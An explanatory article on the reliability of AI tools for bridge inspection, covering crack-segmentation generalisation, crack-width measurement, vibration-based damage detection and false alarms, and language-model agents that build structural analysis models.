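In *CrackSegFlow*, Asadi, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the same network on each of five datasets and tested it on the others. Four datasets show asphalt and the fifth, S2DS, shows concrete. The table gives F1 in percent. The entries for training and testing on the same dataset come from a separate test in the same study, which gives exact figures for three datasets.

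| Trained on | CrackTree260 | CRACK500 | CrackLS315 | CFD | S2DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrackTree260 | 55.1 | 48.4 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 38.7 |
| CRACK500 | 37.0 | 72.7 | 33.9 | 64.0 | 53.7 |
| CrackLS315 | 47.4 | 46.1 | 52.3 | 50.8 | 38.7 |
| CFD | 18.5 | 55.5 | 18.5 | – | 39.6 |
| S2DS | 28.1 | 53.6 | 23.6 | 51.7 | – |

Each column uses one set of test photographs, so scores are best compared within a column. On CRACK500, the network scores 72.7% after training on photographs from the same dataset and 46 to 56% after training on any other. On CrackTree260, the score falls from 55.1% to as little as 18.5%. The choice of network matters much less. On one large dataset, seven designs all had an IoU between 57 and 64%.

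Some of this loss comes from how people drew the masks. CrackTree260 and CrackLS315, the two datasets with one-pixel labels, have the lowest scores in the table. Asadi and colleagues also trained networks on artificial photographs that kept the surface of the original dataset but copied the typical amount of crack per image from the new one. F1 rose by about 15 points on average, and the worst result, 18.5% for a network trained on CFD and tested on CrackTree260, rose to 51.3%. Since the surfaces hadn't changed, much of the original loss probably came from differences in the cracks and their labels.

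The method needs masks for a tenth of the new dataset's training photographs. A bridge owner could label a similar sample of their own photographs, and would need some labelled ones anyway to test how well a detector works on their bridges.

Another remedy is to pool datasets. OmniCrack30k combines 30,017 images from 20 earlier datasets, covering concrete, asphalt, masonry, ceramics and steel. Rostami and colleagues started with SAM2, a general-purpose segmentation model, and adapted it to cracks by retraining about 30,000 of its 39 million adjustable numbers on OmniCrack30k. They then tested it on three datasets left out of training:

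| Test data | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| OmniCrack30k test images | 62.5% | 45.5% |
| Road420 | 67.8% | 51.2% |
| Facade390 | 67.5% | 50.9% |
| Concrete3k | 74.5% | 59.3% |

The model did better on the unfamiliar datasets than on its own test images. This is encouraging, since its scores didn't collapse on any of the three as scores did in the five-dataset table. The result doesn't rule out a loss of performance in new surroundings, because the three datasets may simply be easier. OmniCrack30k includes images up to 4,608 pixels wide, and the model receives every image at 256 by 256 pixels. In the widest images, a crack nine pixels wide shrinks to half a pixel. The images in the other three datasets are at most 500 pixels wide and lose far less detail.

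A version of the model with almost six times as many parameters scored 68.0% on OmniCrack30k, but its average on the three new datasets was 71.0%, only slightly above the small version's 69.9%. A mid-sized version was the best of the four sizes on Facade390 and the worst on Road420. An owner therefore can't choose a model for one kind of structure based on how it ranked on another.

False alarms also depend on the surroundings. 堀口, 本澤 and colleagues tested an AI crack detector on the piers of a Japanese viaduct in *AI を用いたコンクリートのひび割れ自動検出技術の実用化に関する検討*. It was much faster and cheaper than close-up inspection, but it often flagged marks left by the formwork (the mould for the wet concrete) as cracks. When the detector only advises an inspector, the inspector can quickly dismiss these marks.

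### Measuring crack width

Inspection manuals sort cracks by width, with limits as fine as 0.1 mm. Rostami and colleagues compared their measurements from a small sample, 21 phone photographs of 11 cracks, with digital caliper readings. At 41 points on ten of the cracks, photographed from 20 cm, the average error was 7.3% (6.6% on simple cracks and 9.1% on branching ones) and the largest was 26%.

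The narrowest point was 0.5 mm wide, so the test provides little evidence about hairline cracks. At the three points of that width, the software was off by 0.05 to 0.08 mm, or about one pixel. The same error on a 0.2 mm crack would be 25 to 40% of its width, enough to put the crack in the wrong class under some manuals.

The eleventh crack, 1.5 mm wide, shows the effect of distance:

| Distance | Length covered by one pixel | Measured width | Error |
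|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.036 mm | 1.50 mm | 0% |
| 30 cm | 0.076 mm | 1.52 mm | 1% |
| 40 cm | 0.101 mm | 2.02 mm | 35% |
| 60 cm | 0.152 mm | 3.39 mm | 126% |
| 120 cm | 0.303 mm | 6.06 mm | 304% |

At 120 cm, the crack should have been about five pixels wide, but the mask was twenty pixels wide. The error came from the network marking too much of the concrete as crack, not from the conversion to millimetres. The mask had also broken into four pieces.

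Rostami and colleagues recommend that each pixel cover no more than 0.08 mm. This is hard to achieve with a drone, which has to keep its distance. From 3 metres, a camera with the same number of pixels as the phone would need a telephoto lens equivalent to about 320 mm on a full-frame camera. Each photograph would then cover roughly 24 by 32 cm, so a wall 10 metres long and 5 metres high would take more than 600 photographs, even with no overlap.

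Better cameras can measure finer cracks from further away. MLIT, Japan's transport ministry, has published tests from December 2025 of two tools on mortar panels with cracks 0.05 to 1.0 mm wide. One is a robot arm with a professional camera and a long lens, 2.5 metres from the panels. The other uses a phone at 1 metre.

| Crack width | Error, robot arm | Error, phone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 mm | 0.06 mm | 0.74 mm |
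| 0.1 mm | 0.04 mm | 0.76 mm |
| 0.2 mm | 0.03 mm | 0.73 mm |
| 0.3 mm | 0.09 mm | 0.50 mm |
| 1.0 mm | 0.23 mm | 0.13 mm |

The phone covered the panels in 95 seconds, compared with 504 for the robot arm, but its width measurements are too inaccurate to use for hairline cracks. On a column with eight mock cracks, the robot arm measured widths of 0.16 to 0.73 mm. The phone tool missed two of the cracks and measured the other six at 0.93 to 3.45 mm.

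The phone did much better with spalling, where pieces of concrete have broken away. On four damaged patches averaging about 87 square centimetres, its typical error was 14 square centimetres, compared with 12 for the robot arm. A tool that is accurate enough for one kind of damage may therefore be far too inaccurate for another.

### How often inspectors find known cracks

An imperfect tool might still be an improvement, because inspectors miss damage too. For *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges, Volume I* (2001), the US Federal Highway Administration had 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies examine the same test bridges. As a group, they gave each part of a bridge four or five different condition ratings on average. The agency estimated that 95% of ratings fall within two points of the average, so two inspectors could differ by four points on a ten-point scale.

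Inspectors did worse at finding small cracks. In more than 300 close examinations of welded details that had small crack indications, they made only 12 correct identifications. Seven of the 44 inspectors made all 12. In another task, 22 teams estimated how much of a concrete deck had delaminated (separated into layers below the surface). The correct figure was about 19%, and only five teams came within five percentage points of it. FHWA had forbidden the teams to mark the deck, which may have made their maps of the damage less accurate.

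Campbell and colleagues ran a more controlled test at Purdue University. They hung steel specimens from a frame about 25 feet (8 metres) above the ground and had 30 working inspectors examine them from a lift. The painted specimens contained 70 known cracks. The average inspector found 46 of them (65%), the best found 86% and the worst 31%. Each inspector also reported between 14 and 268 cracks that weren't there, 90 on average, so only about one report in three was right.

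A 1-inch (25 mm) crack had a 50% chance of being detected, and a 5½-inch (140 mm) crack had a 90% chance. Inspectors who looked from the ground, some with binoculars, found only 4% of the cracks, partly because the girders' bottom flanges hid some of them. A drone that photographs a bridge from the wrong angle would miss cracks for the same reason.

The inspectors' 65% is not comparable with the F1 scores of crack detectors. The inspectors were looking for fatigue cracks in steel, while the detectors were mostly tested on images of concrete and asphalt. The 65% is also based on counting cracks, and the F1 scores on counting pixels. Campbell and colleagues knew where the cracks were because they had made them, whereas the reference in most crack datasets is a mask drawn by someone looking at the photograph. A crack too faint for that person to see counts as background, so a detector can score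 100% on such data without finding any of the cracks that people miss.

A fair test would have the tool and a group of inspectors examine the same structure with known cracks, then compare how many cracks of each size they found and how many false reports they made. A tool that found 65% of the cracks at Purdue would match the average inspector but not the best.

The test should also include inspectors who use the tool, because the inspector and the tool may miss the same cracks. If each misses 35% of cracks, together they miss about 12% only if their misses are independent, which is doubtful. All 30 inspectors at Purdue missed the same three cracks, one of them 83 mm long, which would be practically impossible if every crack were equally hard to see. If those cracks are just as faint in a photograph, the tool will probably miss them too.

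### Japan's catalogue of inspection tools

Japan has made such tools part of official bridge inspection. MLIT's *点検支援技術性能カタログを拡充* (2026) announces additions to a catalogue that listed 407 inspection technologies on 1 April 2026. Of these, 141 work from images: 91 for bridges, 40 for tunnels and 10 for slopes and other earthworks. Some are camera systems without AI. Since fiscal year 2022, inspectors of bridges and tunnels on ministry-managed national highways have had to use catalogue technologies, except where the technology would not save work or maintain quality.

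Japan Bridge Engineering Center's *「橋梁の点検支援技術」に関する公募要領* (2025), a call for new entries to the catalogue, sets out the requirements for bridge inspection tools. Developers must already have tried their tool on a real structure or a realistic model. Tests, normally on government-managed structures, then check whether the tool captures a bridge's condition reliably, saves work, is economical and is practical on site. The catalogue excludes tools that depend on an operator's subjective judgement. Developers of automatic crack mapping must explain the algorithm, its accuracy and its conditions of use, and show that the results are repeatable, but the crack map doesn't have to match one drawn by a person.

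The ministry requires a minimum accuracy for pavement tools. The call for bridge tools sets no such minimum, although the organisers leave out tools whose results suggest they would be unusable on site. The catalogue's appendix lists the phone tool's errors of more than 0.7 mm on hairline cracks, so any engineer can compare them with the robot arm's. MLIT's introductory chapter, *性能カタログの活用にあたって*, describes the catalogue as a reference for inspectors comparing tools, which makes an entry more like a data sheet than a safety certificate.

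The standard tests also have limits. Japan Bridge Engineering Center's *標準試験方法について（橋梁）* (2024) explains that they use restricted, repeatable conditions so that results are comparable. A flat mortar panel has no formwork marks, stains or old repairs, so errors on a real pier may be larger. The call requires a new test if the developer changes a component that the published performance depends on. Retraining an AI tool's network should count as such a change.

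Under inspection guidelines revised in March 2024, a qualified inspector need not view every member from close up if other methods clearly allow an equally reliable rating. The inspector still decides the rating, but if the only evidence for a member is a crack map made by AI and nobody looks at the photographs, this is unchecked use, even though an engineer signs the report. The requirement of equal reliability is also hard to apply without knowing how reliable close-up inspection is. The American results suggest that it may not be very reliable for fine cracks in steel, so a tool could meet the requirement and still miss many of them.

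Automated surveys of road surfaces are common in the United States. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which 18 states were using 3D laser systems to collect pavement data and 17 more planned to. A missed crack in a road surface is much less likely to cause a death than a missed crack in a bridge girder.

### Damage that photographs don't show

Some of the most serious damage is out of sight. Japan Bridge Engineering Center lists conditions that inspectors can't judge by looking, and asks developers for tools that can detect them:

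- **Prestressing steel.** Many concrete bridges contain steel cables, stretched tight to keep the concrete squeezed together. The cables are usually buried in the concrete, so a photograph can't show whether they have corroded, snapped or lost tension.
- **Reinforcement.** Salt can build up around the bars before rust makes the concrete crack or flake.
- **Painted steel.** A crack in the paint may or may not mean a crack in the steel below it.
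- **Bolts.** Rust can hold a broken bolt in place, so that it looks sound.
- **Foundations.** A river can wash away the ground under a pier, out of view below the water.
- **Deck slabs.** Under the asphalt, repeated traffic loads can break the top of the slab into rubble, by which time it has already lost much of its strength.

A clean photograph can be especially misleading for a deck slab. 餘久保 and 白戸 (2020) point out in *道路構造物の点検・監視の高度化と省力化に向けた取組み* that a slab with internal damage can fall through before the cracks on its underside become pronounced, so even a perfect crack detector would find little wrong with it. Inspectors need other methods to find such damage, such as radar, infrared cameras or sensors fixed to the bridge, many of which are also in the Japanese catalogue.

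## Detecting damage from vibration measurements

A deck slab that is breaking up under its asphalt is usually less stiff than it was, so the bridge vibrates differently, even though the damage may not show in a photograph. Structural health monitoring looks for such changes in vibration. Sensors fixed to a structure or passing over it record its movement, and software analyzes the recordings to assess its condition automatically.

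Every bridge has natural frequencies, at which it keeps vibrating after a push. For a weight on a spring there is just one:

f = (1/2π) × √(k/m)

where k is the stiffness and m the mass. Losing 10% of the stiffness lowers the frequency by about 5%. A bridge has many natural frequencies, each with its own mode shape, the pattern in which the deck moves. Wind and traffic shake a bridge all the time, so engineers only need to attach accelerometers and let software pick out the frequencies at which it responds most strongly.

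A healthy bridge's natural frequencies also change, because cold weather stiffens the bridge and heavy vehicles add mass. The main span of Stavå bridge in Norway has a deck of about 150 tonnes. Hagen and Andersen (2024), in *Asset management, condition monitoring and Digital Twins*, estimate that a 100-tonne tank transporter would lower the bridge's first natural frequency from 1.4 to 1.1 cycles per second (hertz, Hz). Without data on the vehicle, an engineer could mistake this drop for a 40% loss of stiffness.

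### The Z24 bridge

The standard test case is Z24, a concrete highway bridge in Switzerland with a 30-metre main span. It dated from 1963 and had no known structural problems, but according to *Modal Identification and Damage Detection on a Concrete Highway Bridge*, a new railway required a replacement with a longer side span. Researchers monitored the old bridge for most of a year and then damaged it in stages before it was demolished at the end of 1998.

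The researchers caused drastic damage in stages during August and September. *SpectralTCN* reports that they lowered a pier by up to 95 mm, broke concrete off 24 square metres of the underside, and cut first two and then four of the 16 prestressing cables.

Temperature changed the bridge's natural frequency much more than damage did. *On topological data analysis for structural dynamics* (2022) reports changes of about 30% from temperature and 7% from damage. Air temperatures ranged from −9 to 36 °C during the monitoring, according to *On the application of topological data analysis* (2022). If the bridge were a single spring, a 7% drop in frequency would mean a loss of about 14% of its stiffness. One corroded cable would probably lower the frequency far less.

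A control chart can separate the effects of temperature and damage on natural frequencies. Peeters and De Roeck (2001) used data from the undamaged Z24 bridge to fit a model that predicts each natural frequency from the temperature, then compared new measurements with the predictions. If a frequency falls outside the model's confidence interval, something other than temperature has probably changed it.

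In an invented example, a year of healthy data gives

predicted frequency = 4.10 − 0.01 × T

where T is the temperature in °C. The residual, which is the measured frequency minus the predicted one, has a standard deviation of 0.02 Hz. The engineer draws control limits at three standard deviations, or ±0.06 Hz.

| Temperature | Predicted | Measured | Residual | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 °C | 3.80 Hz | 3.81 Hz | +0.01 Hz | No |
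| 8 °C | 4.02 Hz | 4.02 Hz | 0.00 Hz | No |
| −5 °C | 4.15 Hz | 4.02 Hz | −0.13 Hz | Yes |

The lowest frequency in the table is not a sign of damage. The 4.02 Hz reading is normal on a mild day but suggests possible damage in frost.

A chart of single readings is poor at finding small, lasting changes. One remedy is a moving average that gives recent residuals more weight:

z_today = 0.2 × residual_today + 0.8 × z_yesterday

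Averaging cancels much of the daily scatter, so the limits for the average, z, can be set at ±0.02 Hz, a third as wide as those for single readings. A lasting drop of 0.03 Hz would usually stay inside the limits for single readings, but it would push z past its limit in about five days.

The chart's reliability depends on its temperature model. *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (2022) attributes a rise in Z24's frequencies during very cold periods to stiffening of the deck. A straight line fitted only to mild weather could predict too low a frequency in frost. A damaged bridge might then match the prediction and raise no alarm. The healthy data should therefore cover all seasons. The Z24 data can't show how well a chart detects damage in frost, because the researchers damaged the bridge only in late summer.

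### From detection to remaining life

A control chart can show that a bridge has changed, but an engineer who has to repair it needs to know more. Tomassini, García-Macías and Ubertini (2025), in *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Real-Time Damage Assessment of Bridge Networks*, use a common ladder of four tasks, due to Rytter:

| Task | Question | Data a learned model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Has the structure changed? | Measurements from the healthy structure |
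| Location | Where is the damage? | Examples of damage in known places |
| Quantification | How bad is it? | Examples of known severity |
| Prognosis | How long will the structure last? | Records of how such damage grows, and expected loads |

The upper tasks are harder because different kinds of damage can have the same effect. On a symmetrical bridge, a crack a quarter of the way from the left end lowers the natural frequencies exactly as much as the same crack a quarter of the way from the right. Slight damage in a highly stressed place can also lower a frequency as much as severe damage elsewhere. Mode shapes help distinguish some of these cases, but a model still has to learn which pattern belongs to which damage. It can learn this from labelled examples, which are measurements from structures with confirmed damage.

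Vibration measurements from damaged bridges hardly exist. Owners repair or close a bridge when they find serious damage, and they won't let researchers crack a girder on a bridge that is carrying traffic. Zhang and Liang (2025) add in *Domain Adaptation in Structural Health Monitoring of Civil Infrastructure* that many existing structures also lack baseline measurements from when they were healthy.

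Sensors on vehicles could cover many more bridges, but they don't solve this problem. Calderon Hurtado, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Field Validation of a Fully Customised Vehicle Scanning System*, drove a 20 kg electric car across a footbridge in Sydney at 0.17 metres per second. The car's sensors measured the same first natural frequency, 6.65 Hz, as sensors fixed to the bridge. Most earlier field tests also measured only such properties, not damage, partly because engineers can't easily create repeatable damage on a bridge in use.

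Many researchers therefore simulate the damage. *Damage identification for bridges using machine learning* (2024) uses a finite element model of the KW51 bridge to calculate its natural frequencies in nine states of partial failure. For the intact state, it combines 39 sets of measured frequencies with one calculated set. Because nearly all the intact examples are measured and the damaged ones are calculated, a machine learning model could score well by learning to tell measurements from calculations.

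A digital twin is a more ambitious version of the same idea. It is a computer model of one particular structure that engineers or software keep up to date with data from its sensors. Tomassini and colleagues build theirs in stages. They adjust a finite element model until its frequencies and mode shapes match the real bridge, run it with many combinations of reduced stiffness, and train a neural network on the results as a surrogate. As new measurements arrive, they use Bayes' theorem:

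p(x | d) ∝ p(d | x) × p(x)

Here x is the set of stiffnesses of the bridge's parts, d is the measured frequencies and mode shapes, and p(x) describes what engineers believed about x before the measurements. The result is a probability for each possible pattern of damage, so it covers whether there is damage, where it is and how severe it is. The calculation has to try a great many values of x, which the network makes practical.

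Tomassini and colleagues tested the method on two real bridges, Volumni in Italy and Méndez-Núñez in Spain, but the damage was synthetic. The test is good evidence that the method can identify damage from calculated data, but real damage may not resemble a simple reduction in the stiffness of one part.

Some researchers have built or borrowed bridges to get physical examples of damage. *Monitoring data of the openLAB research bridge* (Jansen, Herbers and colleagues, 2025) describes a 45-metre prestressed concrete bridge built to reproduce common structural defects and sensor faults. A few such bridges can't represent every type in a national network, so much of the research is now about whether damage data from one structure can help detect damage in another.

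### Borrowing examples from other bridges

Population-based monitoring pools data from similar structures, so that damage found on one can help diagnose the others. Distribution shift makes this difficult, because a healthy bridge may have a lower natural frequency than a damaged one of a different length. Domain adaptation tries to remove this shift by transforming the data from both bridges until they are comparable.

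Suppose bridge A has a first natural frequency of 4.0 Hz when healthy and 3.6 Hz with a failed bearing. Bridge B has never been damaged, and its first natural frequency is 6.0 Hz. A rule that reports damage below 3.8 Hz works for A but is useless for B. If engineers divide each reading by that bridge's healthy average, A's readings become 1.0 when healthy and 0.9 with the failed bearing, and a rule that reports damage below 0.95 can apply to both bridges. This assumes that a failed bearing lowers both bridges' frequencies by the same proportion.

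Practical methods use many measurements and more flexible transformations. Many of them look for a transformation φ that makes the averages of the two datasets agree:

distance = ‖average of φ(data from A) − average of φ(data from B)‖

Some researchers train one network to identify which bridge a measurement came from and another to transform the data so that the first network fails. Zhang and Liang warn that taking this transformation too far can also erase subtle signs of damage.

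Matching averages can also go wrong when one bridge has only healthy data, as is usual. Suppose half of A's readings are healthy (1.0) and half are damaged (0.9), for an average of 0.95, while all of B's readings are healthy and average 1.0. A method that shifts B's data to match A's average moves every healthy reading to 0.95, on the boundary between healthy and damaged. Researchers call it negative transfer when borrowed data make a model worse.

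Poole, Dervilis and colleagues (2025), in *Active transfer learning for structural health monitoring*, reduce this risk by adding a few labels from the new bridge. Their software selects the measurements whose labels would be most informative, and an engineer inspects the bridge at those moments. This reduced the number of labels needed, but the three bridges tested were laboratory models in a climate chamber.

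Zhang and Liang reviewed 68 studies of domain adaptation published up to October 2025. They conclude that it has improved generalisation significantly, but that moving from controlled settings to real infrastructure remains a formidable challenge. Studies use different datasets and measures of success, which makes them hard to compare, and they often neglect uncertainty.

The review's tables briefly describe the test structures for 67 entries. More than 25 of these descriptions mention laboratory models, specimens or simulations. Others involve full-size structures, including highway bridges, the Canton Tower in China and, in three entries, the Z24 bridge. None of the descriptions mentions damage that developed in ordinary service. One set of railway bridges did change while in service, but because of a retrofit.

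Even the label "real bridge" can mislead. The review applies it to *Adversarial Auxiliary Weighted Subdomain Adaptation for Open-Set Deep Transfer Bridge Damage Diagnosis*, which took one of its datasets from the old Kando Bridge in Japan. After a new bridge had replaced it, researchers placed sensors beside the spots they planned to damage, then cut into the steel. An owner can't position sensors this way without knowing where damage will occur.

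### False alarms and the cost of closing a bridge

Detection needs no damage data, but it does need a limit, and any limit produces false alarms. Suppose an owner checks 100 bridges every day with a false-alarm rate of 1%:

100 × 365 × 0.01 = 365 false alarms a year

Suppose a system monitoring a group of bridges raises one false alarm a day. If one of the bridges develops serious damage during the year and the system detects it, only 1 alarm in 366 is real. After 200 false alarms, engineers may respond more slowly to the next one.

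Wider limits reduce the number of false alarms but delay the detection of real damage. If the invented bridge's residuals, which have a standard deviation of 0.02 Hz, are normally distributed and independent from day to day, a false-alarm rate of 1% puts the limits at 2.6 standard deviations. To get only one false alarm a year from 100 such bridges, the owner would have to widen the limits to 4.2 standard deviations.

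| Lasting drop in frequency | Chance of an alarm each day, limits at 2.6 | Chance of an alarm each day, limits at 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 Hz | 66% | 12% |
| 0.02 Hz | 6% | 0.07% |

With the wider limits, the larger drop takes about eight days on average to trigger an alarm, which may be acceptable for slow corrosion. The smaller drop takes nearly four years. Averaging over several days improves the trade-off between false alarms and detection delay, but residuals are seldom independent in practice. For example, a heatwave that the temperature model handles badly can set off alarms on many bridges for a week.

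A control chart also takes no account of what happens after an alarm. Li, Beck and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk*, set the limit by cost instead. At regular intervals, the bridge manager either closes the bridge or keeps it open until the next decision. Closing it costs C_W in detours and lost time. Keeping it open risks a collapse, which costs C_F and has probability q before the next decision. The lowest expected cost from now on is

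V = the smaller of C_W and [q × C_F + γ × (1 − q) × expected V at the next decision]

where γ is a discount factor that gives later costs less weight. The last term matters because waiting brings more data, which may show that the bridge can stay open.

The software keeps a probability distribution for the depth of a fatigue crack and the stresses that drive it, and updates both from strain or cable-force readings. It then simulates many possible futures to find the threshold of predicted failure probability that gives the lowest average cost. It repeats the calculation when new data arrive.

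Li and colleagues tested the method on data from two cables of a cable-stayed bridge in China. Inspectors had found broken wires in one cable in the sixth year of monitoring. The method would have given a warning for that cable in the fifth year, in month 53, and none for the healthy cable. On a steel bridge in Sweden, the expected cost was €1.287 million with a threshold updated at each decision, compared with €3.31 million with one fixed at the start. That calculation used five later sets of measurements that a manager would not have had at the time, so it demonstrates the procedure but doesn't show how accurate its forecasts would have been.

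The result also depends on the monetary values assumed. Li and colleagues value a life at €1.67 million. In a simplified case with a single decision, where closing the bridge costs €1 million and a collapse costs €50 million, closure is worthwhile only if the probability of collapse exceeds 2%. That threshold is hundreds of times the Eurocode's target failure probability for a structural member over 50 years. A manager who uses such a method would need a separate upper limit on risk that applies regardless of cost.

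Another weakness is that the method offers only two actions, neither of which is sending an inspector. An inspection is the obvious response to a suspicious reading and costs far less than closing the bridge. The Swedish data include the moment a steel member cracked, and with a short forecast period the method would not have issued a warning then. Li and colleagues attribute this to the limited severity of the damage and the assumed costs.

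### Alarms that led to repairs and load limits

Laflamme, Blasch and Ubertini (2026), in *Roadmap*, judge that AI for monitoring civil structures is still generally in the research and experimental stage. Owners lack concrete evidence that it produces information they can act on. Developers have mostly tested it on components and models that don't scale up well, and most structures differ too much for a method to transfer easily from one to another. Owners also need outputs they can interpret and trust, and nobody has systematically assessed the risks of using AI for monitoring.

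According to Laflamme and colleagues, the lack of labelled data is probably the most important obstacle. They suggest generating the data with digital twins, but these are difficult to build automatically, and their accuracy depends on what the sensors can measure.

Ubertini is also an author of the paper by Tomassini and colleagues, which describes the move of damage detection into practice across bridge networks as nearly complete. Its main example is the Italian road company Anas, which in 2022 began a €275 million programme to put vibration monitoring on 1,000 bridges by 2026. The two judgements are compatible if the second covers only detection, for which a control chart is enough. Installing sensors on 1,000 bridges doesn't show that their alarms are useful. If each bridge had a 1% chance of a false alarm each day, the programme would produce about 3,650 false alarms a year.

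Bridges where an alarm led to action provide better evidence. One is the Vänersborg bridge in Sweden, a steel railway lifting bridge from 1916 that was the source of the Swedish data Li and colleagues used. Leander, Nyman and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset for damage detection retrieved from a monitored bridge*, report that a machine-learning system raised an alarm about an opening of the bridge late on 9 March 2023. The bridge's manager ordered an emergency inspection, which found a large crack in a member near the counterweight. Engineers strengthened that member and its counterpart on the other side. According to CNet's *IoT News, Updates and Insights*, the discovery also led to the bridge's closure.

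AI played a part in this, but people did the inspection and decided what to do. IoTBridge (2024), the company that runs the system, says its AI picks out train crossings and bridge openings from the continuous recordings and looks for changes in the bridge's behaviour. Conditions were also favourable. The clearest signal was a sudden jump in the readings from two strain gauges that happened to be close to the crack, so the system didn't have to infer damage from a small shift in frequency. The bridge also moves in much the same way each time it opens, which makes changes easier to see than under mixed traffic. Leander and colleagues, some of whom work for IoTBridge, don't say how many false alarms the system had raised since 2021.

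The alarm at Stavå bridge, a 1942 concrete arch on Norway's main north–south road, used a fixed threshold rather than AI. The system calculated the average acceleration over each second and sent an alert whenever that average exceeded the threshold. This happened about once a day until 7 April 2021, when the alerts became more frequent. By midday the next day they were less than 20 minutes apart.

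An inspector went to the bridge the next morning and found no damage. He had concentrated on the northern half, where the sensors showed the strongest movement. Over the weekend, analysts noticed that the largest movements began just as northbound vehicles drove onto the bridge at its southern end. A second inspection on 12 April found that the concrete under the southeast bearing had crushed. The road authority closed one lane and allowed only one heavy vehicle on the bridge at a time until a temporary bridge opened almost a year later. The simple threshold had detected the problem, but the bridge had stayed open to normal traffic for four days while people worked out what the alerts meant.

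Hagen and Andersen, who work for the software supplier and the road authority, rate this kind of accelerometer-based monitoring at technology readiness level 7, a prototype demonstrated in operation. They tried machine learning only afterwards, training an isolation forest on measurements from January 2021. This method makes random cuts through the data and flags readings that are separated from the rest after only a few cuts. It showed signs of trouble from about 21 March, more than two weeks before the alerts increased. A simpler method, adding up nine indicators and setting a threshold, showed the trend from about 25 March, only a few days later.

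Both tests were done with hindsight, and any defect already present in January would have counted as normal. Hagen and Andersen compared two alert limits for the nine indicators. Limits that allowed each indicator one alert a month produced no alerts in February and 86 in March, but 48 of those came from a single indicator. Limits that allowed one a week produced 29 in February and 189 in March, compared with about 36 expected in a normal month. The weekly limits gave the clearer warning but would also cause regular false alarms. The road authority had no agreed criteria for how much acceleration was too much, so in March it would have needed a long analysis or an expensive inspection to justify restricting the road.

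## Language models that build and run structural analyses

Monitoring can show that a bridge has changed, but engineers need a calculation model to work out how much load it can now carry. They also need such models for new buildings. Preparing one is slow because someone has to enter every joint, member, support and load, mostly through the menus of a finite element program. Several research groups now do this work with language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

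Developers seldom let the language model do the mechanics as well. In *OraclePhys* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 identified the governing storey in only half of the harder test structures, about as well as a 30-line formula. Usually, the language model reads a description and writes an input file, and conventional software solves the equations. A language model that plans steps and uses software in this way is called a language-model agent. The solver's arithmetic is still dependable, but it solves the structure described in the file, even if the engineer meant a different one.

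### From a description to a bending moment

*A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits the work of structural analysis among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions. The agents might receive this description of an invented frame, with loads like those in the paper's tests: "A steel frame has one bay 6 metres wide and one storey 4 metres high. Both columns are fixed at the base. The beam carries 10 kN per metre, and a wind load of 50 kN pushes the top left corner to the right." The description also gives the members' bending stiffness, with the columns' sections about twice as stiff as the beam's (I = 120 million mm⁴ for the columns and 55 million mm⁴ for the beam).

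1. One agent extracts the dimensions, supports, loads and section properties into a structured file, and another plans the order of assembly.
2. A third agent writes the nodes, or joints: 1 at (0, 0), 2 at (6, 0), 3 at (0, 4) and 4 at (6, 4). It also fixes nodes 1 and 2 to the ground.
3. A fourth agent writes the members: columns from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 4, and a beam from 3 to 4.
4. A fifth agent attaches 10 kN per metre to the beam and 50 kN to node 3.
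5. Two more agents translate all this into commands for OpenSees, an open-source analysis program, which solves for the displacements and forces.

The largest bending moment is at the foot of the right-hand column. For a frame this simple, an engineer can check it with a textbook formula. If q is the load per metre, H the wind load, L the span and h the height, then

k = (I_beam / L) / (I_column / h) = 0.306

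M = qL² / [12(k + 2)] + (Hh / 2) × (3k + 1) / (6k + 1) = 13.0 + 67.6 ≈ 80.7 kN·m

The top of the frame moves about 11 mm sideways. The supports push back with 60 kN upwards and 50 kN to the left, which balances the loads.

Now suppose that an agent makes a mistake. OpenSees would run normally in all of these cases:

| Mistake in the input | Largest bending moment | Total support reactions |
|---|---|---|
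| None | 80.7 kN·m, foot of right column | 60 kN up, 50 kN sideways |
| Beam and column sections swapped | 63.8 kN·m, foot of right column | Unchanged |
| Beam load left out | 67.6 kN·m, foot of right column | 0 kN up, 50 kN sideways |
| Column bases pinned instead of fixed | 124.9 kN·m, top of right column | Unchanged |
| Two separate nodes at the top right corner, one for the beam and one for the column | 380 kN·m, foot of left column | Unchanged |

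Adding up the reactions, a common first check, reveals only the missing load. The swapped sections are worse, because the calculated moment is 21% too low and the reactions still balance. The double node means the beam no longer rests on the right-hand column, but it is almost invisible on a drawing because both nodes are in the same place.

Geng and colleagues included a short conventional program that checks for duplicate nodes, duplicate members, members whose ends match no node, and nodes that belong to no member. If it finds any, the agents write the geometry again, up to five times. This would catch the double node but not swapped sections, a wrong support or a missing load.

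### Twenty plane frames and ten 3D frames

The test set has 20 two-dimensional frames, with three or five bays and one to five storeys in each bay. Geng and colleagues ran every frame ten times because a language model can give different answers to the same text. In the first study, from March 2026, the agents got 18 frames right in all ten runs and each of the other two right in nine. The agents used two open models of modest size, GPT-OSS 120B for reasoning and Llama 3.3 70B for translation.

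Geng, Liu and colleagues extended the system to two commercial programs, SAP2000 and ETABS, in *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (April 2026). They also asked two general-purpose models to write each input file in one go. The table shows the share of correct runs.

| System | OpenSees | SAP2000 | ETABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues' agents | 98% | 100% | 99% |
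| Gemini 3 Pro alone | 79% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 18% | 0% | 0% |

The agents' success rate was at least 90% on every frame in every program. The zeros came from strict file formats. GPT-5.2 often headed a table "LOAD PATTERNS" where SAP2000 requires "LOAD PATTERN DEFINITIONS", so the import failed. These failures are fairly harmless because no one could mistake them for an answer.

The OpenSees column does not show a more dangerous kind of failure, in which a script runs but gives wrong forces. About 51% of GPT-5.2's scripts ran, but only 18% of all its scripts were correct, so roughly two-thirds of those that ran were wrong. One script placed a beam across a bay that had no storey at that height. Every Gemini 3 Pro script that ran was correct. An engineer could use a tool that visibly fails a fifth of the time, but could not trust any result from a tool whose wrong answers look correct.

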